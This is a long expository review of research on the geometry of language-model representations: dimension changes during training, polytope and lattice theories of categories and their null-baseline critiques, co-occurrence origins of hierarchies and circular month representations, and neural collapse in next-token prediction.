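In the Pythia models, this sensitivity to word order appeared at around training step 1,000. Before then, the number of free choices affected the TwoNN dimension even for shuffled text. Afterwards, it had little effect for shuffled text but still had one for normal sentences. Scores on tests of language and reasoning began to rise at about the same time.

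The dimension itself also fell sharply before step 1,000 and then spread out again, differently at different layers. Lee and colleagues connect this transition with the start of linguistic ability. But it also occurred with shuffled text and with the linear measure, so the fall alone can't show that the model has learned grammar or meaning. The growing difference between normal and shuffled text is more specific evidence of such learning.

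### Expansion and compression during pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the activations for longer, in Pythia and OLMo-2 models. They used effective rank, a linear measure calculated from the share pᵢ of the variance along each principal component:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

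If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, the effective rank is 10. For the cloud with one eigenvalue of 90 and a hundred of 0.1, the effective rank is about 2.2, so low-variance directions affect it far less than they affect the 99% count.

The effective rank at the last layer, measured on the last token of web texts, went through three phases during training. It collapsed at the start, while the learning rate was ramping up, and the models produced repetitive text at this stage. It then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank as variance became concentrated in the dominant directions. The intermediate layers went through the same phases. The prediction error did not reflect these changes, since it fell almost steadily throughout. OLMo-2 7B appeared to change further late in training, so there may be more than three phases.

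Li and colleagues linked the phases to what the models had learned. They compared the models' predictions with those of a simple program that finds the longest match for the preceding words in the training data and counts what came next. On a set of trivia questions, nearly 90% of those matches were five tokens or shorter. Agreement with this program peaked near the end of the expansion. Most of the improvement on the trivia questions came later, during the compression. Li and colleagues infer that models first memorise short phrases and then learn to use longer contexts.

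One of their experiments complicates this account. Removing the ten directions with the most variance barely changed Pythia-1B's accuracy on a science quiz, which went from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 22.5%, about what guessing among four options would give. So the directions that come to dominate during compression are not sufficient for the task, and apparently not necessary either. Longer training may produce both compression and better answers, without one causing the other.

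A small mathematical model may explain the phases. Li and colleagues trained a linear network to predict classes from an activation with fewer dimensions than there are classes. When some classes were much more common than others, the network's representation expanded as it separated the common classes, then compressed as it reused its dominant directions to fit in the rare ones. The compression did not occur when the classes were equally common or when there were enough dimensions for all of them. Most language models meet both conditions for compression, because a few words are very frequent and the vocabulary is far larger than the model's width. The explanation is plausible, but a linear network leaves out most of what a transformer does.

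The choice of checkpoints can also confound comparisons of training across model families. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks features in the unembedding vectors, which are used to score the possible next tokens. In a Pythia dictionary, 6.5% of the features peaked within the first 1,000 steps and then declined by more than half, compared with 0.015% in OLMo-2 7B. This difference appears to come from the checkpoints, since OLMo has none from before step 150. When the researchers repeated the Pythia-1B analysis starting from step 256, the share fell to 0.012%.

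The missing checkpoints can therefore explain that contrast, but not all the differences. Most OLMo features peaked late in training. In the repeated analysis, 91% of the Pythia features peaked at the first checkpoint it included and did not later fall by half. The researchers list the tokeniser, data mixture, optimiser and spacing of checkpoints as possible reasons.

### Changes after pretraining

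Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it. Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through three stages of this training in Tülu 3.1, a series built on Llama 3.1 8B. The rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and during direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers where one is better. The rank fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model receives a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for example in mathematics.

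The fall coincided with less varied answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more mathematics competition problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. Reinforcement learning seems to have made good answers more frequent while eliminating some unusual ones that occasionally worked.

Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model explore different solutions, but they describe their findings as primarily correlational. Their evidence comes from one series of models, in which the order of the training stages was fixed. Reinforcement learning could reduce both the effective rank and the variety of answers without the drop in rank causing the drop in variety. An experiment that kept the effective rank high during reinforcement learning could test whether one causes the other.

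## Categories as polytopes and the random-vector objection

Measuring clouds in many models and checkpoints shows which shapes are common, but doesn't explain why categories have them. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Choe and colleagues derive a shape from how a model chooses its next token. In their theory, a feature such as "is an animal" is a vector, and a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish is a polytope, a solid with flat faces. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that meaningless categories and random vectors have the same geometry.

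The points in this theory are unembedding vectors, the fixed weights a model uses to score each token. A category is therefore a set of words rather than a set of activations from many texts.

### From output scores to right angles

After a text x, the model takes the dot product of its final activation λ(x) with the unembedding vector γ(y) of every token y. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

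P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

The sum cancels when we divide one token's probability by another's, so the logarithm of the ratio is λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)). Adding a vector v to the activation changes this log ratio by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the text was.

Park and colleagues define a concept as a variable that the text influences and that in turn influences the output, such as whether the next word names an animal. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely, like the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. A vector represents a concept if adding it to the activation makes the concept more likely without affecting any causally separable concept or any finer distinction within the concept. For instance, adding the animal vector should not make birds more likely relative to mammals.

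This requirement gives the vector a length. Adding the animal vector must not change the ratio of the probabilities of "dog" and "cat", so the vector must have the same dot product with every animal word. It must also have the same dot product with every other word, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value zero. The vector's length is then the distance of the animal words from the origin along its direction. Dividing a word's dot product with the vector by the vector's squared length gives 1 for every animal word and 0 for every other word.

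Because the vectors have lengths, they can be added and subtracted. Subtracting the mammal vector from the bird vector gives the vector that shifts the output from mammals to birds, and the vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish are the corners of a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues prove that alternatives form a shape of this kind, called a simplex, if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. If three of the vectors lay on one line, moving along that line could not make one alternative more likely without changing the ratio between the probabilities of the other two.

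The angles between these vectors depend on the coordinates. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix, and every final activation by the matrix that cancels it, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Unlike a rotation, this can change angles, so the model's behaviour alone doesn't determine which vectors are orthogonal. Park and colleagues look for coordinates in which causally separable concepts are orthogonal, and estimate them by whitening:

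g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average γ)

Whitening centres all the unembedding vectors and rescales them to have the same variance in every direction. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so whitening halves the first coordinate and turns the rectangle into a square. The angle between the first two tokens increases from about 53 degrees to 90 degrees.

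In these coordinates, the animal vector must be orthogonal to bird minus mammal, because adding it must not favour one over the other. It must also be orthogonal to mammal minus animal, so the mammal vector is the animal vector plus an orthogonal refinement. If the animal vector has length 3 and the refinement has length 4, the mammal vector has length 5. If the bird vector's refinement also has length 4 and is orthogonal to the mammal vector's refinement, the cosine between the mammal and bird vectors is 9/25, or 0.36. Sibling categories should therefore have similar vectors, because each includes the parent's vector.

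The theory assumes that exact vectors of this kind exist, which Park and colleagues consider unlikely in a trained model. They expect words to scatter around the predicted values. Exact vectors would also make a penguin as much a bird as a robin, so they could not represent the differences in typicality that psychologists study. The argument relies on the softmax step, so it applies only to the output layer. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the inner layers open.

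### The test on WordNet

WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with "dog" below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". For each category, Park and colleagues collected every word below it, including plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. Gemma-2B is a Google model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and unembedding vectors of 2,048 numbers.

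The researchers estimated each category's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which favours directions along which the category's words have similar values. They chose this over averaging the whitened word vectors because individual words scatter widely around the predicted values. If m is the average of those word vectors and C is their covariance matrix, the category's vector has direction C⁻¹m, and its length is the words' average projection onto that direction. They used a regularised estimate of C because a category has far fewer words than the space has dimensions.

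They fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for other words. Held-out members of most categories averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the vocabulary, so that each word received another word's vector, the held-out members also fell to about 0. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0, as predicted. LLaMA-3-8B gave largely similar results.

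Park and colleagues also intervened by adding the vector for animal minus plant. This raised the log ratio of animal words to plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed that of reptile words to mammal words by only −0.06. The result is weaker evidence than it seems. The change in a log ratio is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembedding vectors, so it can be calculated without running the model on any text. The researchers also tested the vectors on words they had used to fit them. And although the average change for reptiles and mammals is small, its standard deviation is 1.2, so for many pairs the odds changed more than threefold in either direction.

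### Nonsense categories with the same geometry

Golechha and colleagues call the orthogonality and the polytopes "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They found the same geometry when they applied the original method to emotions, including opposites such as joy and sadness, and to five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects. They also found it when they replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

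They explain the orthogonality with an example of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. With as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal, and we can give each a length of 1. Now invent a category "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and a category "rube" that contains d, e and f. Divide the bleggs into three kinds, with a as the only "lant", b as the only "nant" and c as the only "blip". By the theory's rule for lengths, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is simply a. All the predicted right angles follow:

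- blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- blegg · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (blegg − rube) · (lant − nant) = 0

This works only if the blegg vector is the average of its tokens, since their sum would give −2 in the first line. With the average, any nested categories satisfy all three relations, whatever the words mean.

Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors orthogonal. But random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with cosines typically about 0.02 from zero, so the relations still hold approximately for invented categories in a real vocabulary.

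The polytopes are even easier to obtain, because any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. A stronger prediction is that each category's words gather at its own corner, but this can also happen by construction. If the vectors for 100 words in 2,048 dimensions are linearly independent, there is a direction along which all 100 have the same projection. A picture that includes the words used to fit the corners will therefore show tight groups even for nonsense categories, so only held-out words can test the prediction. The tetrahedron pictures in Park and colleagues' paper include the words used for fitting.

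The emotion example is less convincing. An earlier version of the objection appeared in a forum post, *The geometry of feelings and nonsense*, where a member of Park's team replied that the plot of joy and sadness had been made without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference between the two was 0.68. The hierarchical relation requires the latter cosine to be 0, so these two emotions do not satisfy it. The slight similarity between the vectors for these opposites is unsurprising, since joy and sadness are both emotions and the words can fit many of the same sentences.

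### What the shuffled vocabulary can settle

The reply acknowledged that the original experiments had lacked baselines, and the published paper includes several. One replaces each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the random parent's vector and the difference between the child and that parent is then far from 0. This is expected for unrelated vectors, because if p and q are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between p and q − p is −0.71. High dimension alone therefore doesn't explain why true parents give a cosine near 0.

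Nested sets do explain the right angle, as the blegg example shows. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vocabulary but kept the sets nested, the cosine for true parents was still near 0. A shuffled "mammal" might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", but all of these also belong to the shuffled "animal", and the shared words are enough to produce the right angle.

To remove this effect, the researchers fitted each category's vector to its own random sample of 70% of the category's words, so the child's words were no longer all among the parent's. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vocabulary but fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled one. A fall of that size is expected, because for random orthogonal word vectors and simple averages, the cosine should be about −0.16 when a child has a quarter of its parent's words and −0.24 when it has half.

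The controls rescue some of the claims:

| Result in Gemma-2B | Do vectors without meaning give it too? |
|---|---|
| Category vectors are the corners of a simplex | Yes |
| Animal is orthogonal to bird minus mammal | Yes |
| Animal is orthogonal to mammal minus animal, with nested sets | Yes |
| The same, with a separate sample for each category | No, the cosine is around −0.2 |
| Held-out members project near 1 | No, they project near 0 |
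| Sibling categories have similar vectors | No, they are nearly orthogonal |

The second row shows why an observed right angle can be uninformative. In the example with lengths 3, 4 and 5, the animal vector has a dot product of 9 with both mammal and bird, so its dot product with their difference is 9 − 9 = 0. For unrelated vectors, the same calculation gives 0 − 0 = 0. Reporting the two dot products separately would distinguish these cases.

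The fourth and fifth rows are nearly the same result. A child category's vector is similar to the average of its words' vectors. If mammal words not used to fit the animal vector still project onto it at about 1, the mammal vector will too, so mammal minus animal must be roughly orthogonal to animal. The main finding that survives is that words in a category share a component, which extends to new members and which subcategories inherit. Trained vectors do have this property, but it is a much weaker result than a geometry of polytopes and right angles.

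The evidence on whitening is also mixed. Park and colleagues found that the cosines were no longer close to 0 without it, so the right angles depend on the chosen coordinates. But *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder found meaningful features when trained on whitened unembedding vectors, and none with a coherent meaning when trained on unwhitened ones. Word co-occurrence may explain the hierarchy that whitening reveals, since Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, reproduce the approximate right angles between parents and children from co-occurrence alone.

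### Hierarchy in the inner layers

Names such as "Babe Ruth" take several tokens, so they have no unembedding vector of their own. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, study such names in the inner layers with a method they call linear hierarchical encoding. For a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", they take the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in an earlier layer and the average activation over the tokens of "Japan" in a later one. The computation that links the two activations is nonlinear, but a matrix can approximate it for small changes. They average these matrices over many examples, then use an approximate inverse of the result to map the later activation for "Japan" back to the earlier layer, which gives a direction for "part of Japan".

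They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The test data came from separate branches of each hierarchy. For example, they fitted the location matrices on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They kept only relations that the model already got right.

"Accuracy" was the share of names whose activation had its largest dot product with the direction of the correct parent. "Causality" was the share of edits that worked, where an edit subtracted the direction of the true parent, added that of another, and succeeded if the model then found the new parent more probable. In Llama 3.1 8B:

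| Method | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation of each parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Linear hierarchical encoding | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Shuffling the parents among names at the same level of the same hierarchy reduced accuracy from 0.74–0.84 to below 0.02 across the four models. The method must therefore identify particular parents, not just distinguish, say, cities from countries. In Llama 3.1 8B, random directions of the same length changed the parent in about 0.1% of cases, compared with 56% for the fitted directions.

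When the method can decode a parent, the direction it finds doesn't always control the output. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, accuracy was 0.80 but causality was only 0.12. Directions fitted on one domain often decoded parents in another but rarely changed the output there. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the directions that affect the output lie in a different subspace for each domain.

They also argue that these subspaces have a similar internal arrangement. To compare them, they use persistent homology, which tracks how clusters and loops appear and disappear as balls around the points grow. By this measure, the average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and the baselines. The baselines were random representations and ordinary text corpora, which differ from the five domains in much more than hierarchy. Applying the same method to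 the same names with scrambled parents would be a better comparison.

In the most ambitious test, researchers edited a place's country and then asked the model separately about its region and continent. After an edit that moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia. Among edits that should have changed all three levels, 30% changed the country, 56% the region and 63% the continent. The country changed least often, even though it was the only level the researchers edited directly. A direction for "part of Morocco" may therefore carry information about Africa that affects the continent without the model inferring it from the country.

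None of this tests whether Park and colleagues' right angles hold in the inner layers. Gangloff (2026) tests this in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, for mathematical concepts such as groups and rings. Most of these concepts have names of several tokens, and their vectors come from activations on whole texts about each concept instead of lists of words. With Park and colleagues' estimator, a concept's vector was not orthogonal to the difference between that vector and the vector of a concept below it in the hierarchy.

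The estimator could have caused the failure, since each concept had at most 90 texts. The models do represent some of the hierarchy that these vectors miss. Gangloff trained a linear probe on statements of the form "x is a c" and tested it on kinds of structure it had not seen. The probe ranked a true statement above a near miss, such as one calling a non-commutative group abelian, about 85% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model and 98% in a 32-billion-parameter one.

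### Concepts as overlapping regions

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) replaces the corners of a polytope with regions. Each attribute, such as "has feathers", has a direction d and a threshold τ. An object with embedding v has the attribute if v·d ≥ τ, so all objects with the attribute lie on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where several attributes hold at once. If birds have feathers and lay eggs, and eagles also hunt, the eagle region lies inside the bird region because eagles must satisfy one more condition.

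These regions form a lattice, a hierarchy in which any two concepts have a most general concept below them (the meet), which has the attributes of both, and a most specific concept above them (the join), which has the attributes they share. Xiong proves that directions and thresholds always produce a lattice. But they do so by determining a table of which objects have which attributes, and every such table produces a lattice, even one filled in at random. As with the simplices, the existence of a lattice is therefore no evidence about language models. The empirical question is whether the table agrees with what people know about the objects.

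To test this, Xiong took animals, plants, foods, events and cognitive concepts from WordNet and used GPT-4o to label their attributes. Discriminant analysis on embeddings from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters recovered these attributes with F1 scores of 70% to 83%, compared with 45% to 50% for a random baseline. Xiong also compared attribute profiles to infer which concepts include others. The best score was 77%, for animals in Llama 3.1 8B, against a random baseline of 47%. Fitting directions to shuffled attribute labels would be a stricter control, because it would show how much the fitting procedure contributes to the scores.

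The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. Xiong's graded version gives the meet the lower of the two concepts' scores on each attribute and the join the higher. This seems backwards, because the meet should have the attributes of both concepts. The examples are also doubtful. The meet of horse and zebra is listed as including "pony", "stallion" and "foal", but it should be empty because nothing is both a horse and a zebra. These words look more like neighbours of "horse" than the result of a logical operation.

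### Choosing a null baseline

A useful null baseline removes the meaning under test but keeps everything else that could produce the result. If the real categories are nested, random vectors remove the nesting as well as the meaning, so a comparison with them can't separate the two effects. Shuffling the vocabulary while keeping the sets nested removes the meaning but not the nesting. The right angle still appeared in that baseline, so it isn't evidence of semantics on its own.

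Nava and Wyart applied the same idea to trees of related words. They measured how well the main directions of variation among the words matched those predicted from the tree. One baseline randomly assigned vectors to words across the whole vocabulary, but any set of related words might beat it, whether or not they formed a hierarchy. A stricter baseline shuffled vectors only among the words of one tree, which kept the topic but removed each word's position in the tree. The real vectors beat both baselines, although the match was much weaker for activations from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama than for Gemma's unembedding vectors.

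The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In Gangloff's study, texts about a mathematical structure projected more strongly onto the vector of its parent than onto that of an unrelated structure in about 90% of comparisons. But parents are also closer in the hierarchy than most unrelated structures. When Gangloff compared ancestors at least three steps away with unrelated structures at the same distance, the share fell to between 50% and 55%, which is indistinguishable from chance. The vectors reflected how close two concepts were, but not whether one included the other.

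## Word statistics as the source of category shape

Park and colleagues derived the shape of categories from what a model has to do at its output, but that shape could also come from the training text. Words in the same category tend to appear in similar contexts, and a model that learns which words appear in which contexts will give such words similar vectors, whether or not the category is useful to the model.

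### A table with two categories

Suppose a tiny corpus describes four living things in six ways. In the table, 1 means that the word occurs in the context and 0 means that it doesn't:

| | eats | barks | has gills | has leaves | grows from a bulb | drops acorns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tulip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| oak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

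Each word shares one context with the other member of its category and none with the other two words. Subtracting each column's average and applying principal component analysis gives three directions:

| Direction | dog | shark | tulip | oak | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The strongest direction separates animals from plants, and the weaker ones split each category into its members. In the resulting space, "dog" is at a distance of 1.41 from "shark" and 2 from "tulip". The categories come entirely from the two shared contexts, because without those columns all four words would be 1.41 apart. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, built a larger table of this kind. Its first direction also separates animals from plants, and its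 second separates mammals from other animals.

Word2Vec learns from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the relevant table is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

An entry in the co-occurrence table is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they occur together twice as often. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier proof that models like Word2Vec learn the leading eigenvectors of this table. A word's embedding has one coordinate for each of these eigenvectors, equal to the word's entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. The table's pattern therefore determines the shape of the embeddings.

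### From word pairs to hierarchies

Nava and Wyart apply this result to hierarchies. They assume that the association between two words depends only on the number of links between them in the WordNet tree and weakens as that number grows. In their data, the average association falls roughly exponentially. By their fitted curve, words one link apart, such as "bird" and "animal", occur together about 1.8 times as often as they would by chance. The figure is 1.18 for two links and 1.05 for three. Individual pairs vary around these averages, but the theory does not model this variation.

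On a perfectly symmetrical tree, this assumption largely determines the eigenvectors. For example, a pattern might be positive on the animal branch and negative on the plant branch. A word outside both branches, such as "organism" at the top, is equally far from each, so their contributions cancel. Multiplying the table by the pattern therefore produces another pattern with the same split. Some eigenvectors give every word at a given level the same value, and the others contrast the branches below a single word and are zero elsewhere.

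Nava and Wyart prove that the leading contrast at a higher branching point is at least as strong as the leading contrast at a lower one. One example is a hierarchy with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. Under their fitted curve, the direction that all seven words share has an eigenvalue of about 3.5, animals against plants has 2.7, and flower against tree and bird against fish each have 1.8. As in the four-word table, broader divisions have larger eigenvalues.

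In their test against shuffled vectors, they used up to 5,000 trees of 15 words under each of many root words. They compared the leading directions as a group because directions of equal strength can mix freely. Both word embeddings and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors passed the test. The theory also predicts that the angles between parents and children differ slightly from 90 degrees, even without noise.

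Nava and Wyart tested their prediction on favourable material, leaving out words with several meanings and sampling only symmetrical trees. The match for Gemma is also correlational. A model that arranged words by meaning for some other reason would match the prediction too, because words with related meanings occur together. The results support the claim that word statistics are enough to produce such a geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchy. This is weaker than Nava and Wyart's conclusion that the organisation may be useful but that its function does not drive it.

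### Circles and timelines

Months and years form sequences rather than trees. Karkada and colleagues assume that the association between two words in such a sequence depends only on the interval between them, so January is as strongly associated with March as June is with August.

The seasons show why this produces a circle. Suppose each season has an association of 2 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. Apart from a direction that all four seasons share, the leading eigenvectors of this association matrix are winter minus summer and spring minus autumn, with equal eigenvalues. Used as coordinates, they place winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), up to a scale factor.

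For the twelve months of the year, the strongest pair of directions is a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle. Weaker pairs complete two cycles, three cycles and so on. If the association decays exponentially with the interval, the variance of the n-th pair is roughly proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ is the decay length in half-years. With σ = 1, the first pair has 3.7 times the variance of the second. A plot of the top two directions therefore shows a circle, and further directions add ripples to it.

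Historical years form an open, rippled curve because they don't repeat in a cycle. A linear probe can still recover the year by adding up waves of increasing frequency until they approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues predict that the probe's squared error falls roughly as 1/r when it uses r directions, and the error fell at this rate in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The predicted curves for months and years also resembled those in a language model's activations.

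They removed the direct evidence about months by deleting every month–month entry from a table of Wikipedia co-occurrences for 25,000 words, then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, except for "May", which has another common meaning. Other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but number words were not. In the mathematical model, the eigenvalues of the seasonal directions grow with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the 144 month–month entries matters less as the vocabulary grows.

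This theory assigns one vector to each word, so it predicts where the average of each weekday's cloud should lie, but not how far individual activations spread around it. It is therefore compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding that few activations lie between the clouds of neighbouring days.

### When distance reflects meaning

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, work out when distances along a circle are meaningful, which having the points in the right order doesn't guarantee. They define a concept as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between each pair. For dates, the distance is the number of days the shorter way around the year, so 31 December and 1 January are one day apart.

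Suppose a continuous map sends different values of a concept to different vectors, as in the definition of a concept manifold, and that these vectors all have length 1. If the set of values is compact (roughly, bounded and including its end points), the inverse map is continuous too. The manifold then has the same topology as the set of values, though it may be bent or unevenly stretched.

A second assumption rules out uneven stretching. For nearby values at distance d, the cosine similarity of their vectors must be a smooth function g(d²) that decreases at zero. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Since g(0) = 1, this is about −2g′(0)d² when d is small, so short steps along the manifold are proportional to short steps in the concept. Adding them up gives

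length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept

For example, if the similarity between nearby dates d days apart were 1 − 0.0002d², each day would add 0.02 to the path's length, and a path of 100 days would have length 2. The straight-line distance between its ends could be much shorter because the path bends.

Modell and colleagues tested this on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, and on dates and colour names in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models. They connected each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between two points through these connections. For dates, the length of this route correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between the two dates. For colours, it matched distance around the colour wheel less closely.

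The years were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart. The correlation between lengths reached 0.99 when the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The uneven spacing conflicts with a strict reading of Karkada and colleagues' assumption that a ten-year gap should look the same anywhere in the century.

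The two theories also differ at very short distances. Under exponential decay, the squared distance between nearby points is proportional to the interval, not to its square. Halving the interval therefore divides the distance by only 1.41, so the measured curve gets longer without limit as the points get closer together. Keeping only the leading directions removes the finest ripples and makes the length finite. This may partly explain why Modell and colleagues generally needed low-dimensional projections to find meaningful lengths.

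### Neural collapse and the next word

These theories mostly describe one vector per word or value, whereas a category manifold contains activations from many texts. Neural collapse, which researchers first observed in image classifiers, concerns such clouds. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, describe four changes in the last layer when training continues after a classifier has stopped making mistakes:

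- Each category's cloud shrinks to its centre.
- The centres become equally long and equally far apart, measured from their overall average. With C categories, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1), so three centres are 120 degrees apart.
- Each category's output weights line up with its centre.
- The classifier chooses the category with the nearest centre.

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to language. It assumes that a model can place the activation for each context anywhere, and works out where the activations go as the training error approaches its minimum. The direction of each activation comes to depend on which words ever follow the context, not on how often each word does. Suppose that after "oil prices" the next word is "rose" 90% of the time and "fell" 10%, and that after "gas prices" the percentages are reversed.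 The activations for the two contexts would converge on the same direction. This is because the model has to keep lowering the scores of words that never follow, relative to the others, to bring their probabilities toward zero, and the part of each activation that does this keeps growing. A finite difference between the two activations still encodes the percentages, but it becomes negligible beside the growing part.

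The growing part closely resembles a centred table of zeros and ones, like the one for dogs and tulips. Zhao and colleagues compared their prediction with a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. After the transformer was trained almost to the lowest possible error, the angles between its activations closely matched the prediction.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also predict that the time a model needs to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the direction's singular value, which is the square root of the eigenvalue in the four-word example. The split between animals and plants should therefore take 58% as long to learn as the finer splits. The proof replaces the usual training loss with squared error, but a two-layer transformer did learn in this order. It separated animals from plants within 20 passes through the data and learned finer groups,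 such as things that live in water, between passes 40 and 200.

In samples of real text, single directions often had no clear meaning, but combining the signs of the five to seven strongest directions produced groups such as past-tense verbs, months and personal names. The researchers identified these groups from lists of their most typical words, which leaves room for selective interpretation.

### Why language only partly collapses

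Wu and Papyan point out that language violates every usual condition for neural collapse. The figures below come from the hundreds of small models that they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories:

| Condition for neural collapse | Language modelling |
|---|---|
| At most one more category than there are dimensions | 29,233 possible next tokens, and at most 1,024 dimensions |
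| Equally common categories | About 16,000 examples per token on average, with a standard deviation above 32,000 |
| One correct category for each input | A comma follows "Once upon a time" only about three-quarters of the time |
| Training well past the last error | Usually only a few passes through the data |

Larger models and longer training still brought some of the changes. Wu and Papyan grouped activations by the next token and found that the groups became tighter relative to the distances between their centres. The token whose centre was nearest to an activation also matched the model's prediction more often. The centres spread more evenly over a sphere, but some pairs remained much closer than others, and the output weights did not consistently line up with the centres.

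Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, agreement with the nearest centre accounted for 49% of the variance in error on new text, and the tightness of the clouds accounted for 19%. Partial collapse therefore accompanies better prediction even when model size and training time are fixed. However, all the models were small, with two layers, and the correlation doesn't show that collapse improves prediction.

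Full collapse would erase most of the category structure described here. The centres for all next words would be equally far apart, so the centre for "dog" would be no closer to the one for "shark" than to the one for "tulip". Deleting the shared contexts from the four-word table has the same effect on the word vectors. The overlap between words both hinders collapse and places related words near each other.

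The theory of Zhao and colleagues allows for such overlap but has a similar difficulty with large corpora. Almost every long context occurs only once, so only one word follows it in the training text. A model that fitted this text perfectly would collapse all contexts with the same next word onto one direction, even if other words could plausibly have followed them. Real models don't fit their training text nearly this well. The theory also requires at least as many dimensions as words, which most language models don't have.

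### What word pairs leave out

Hu and colleagues' findings seem to contradict the statistical account. Language models agreed with one another more than with Word2Vec or GloVe, and scrambling the context reduced their agreement. The models' agreement with Word2Vec and GloVe was highest for words with many close neighbours in Word2Vec's space. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shared geometry can't be reduced to surface statistics.

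That conclusion holds for statistics of word pairs, which can't predict how "hope" moves when a prompt asks about feelings, but not for statistics in general. A table of contexts and next words, like the one in Zhao and colleagues, has a separate entry for each context. Scrambling a prompt changes which words are likely to come next, so an account based on such a table would also predict that scrambling changes the geometry. The Word2Vec vectors also came from news articles, so some of the disagreement may reflect the difference in training text.

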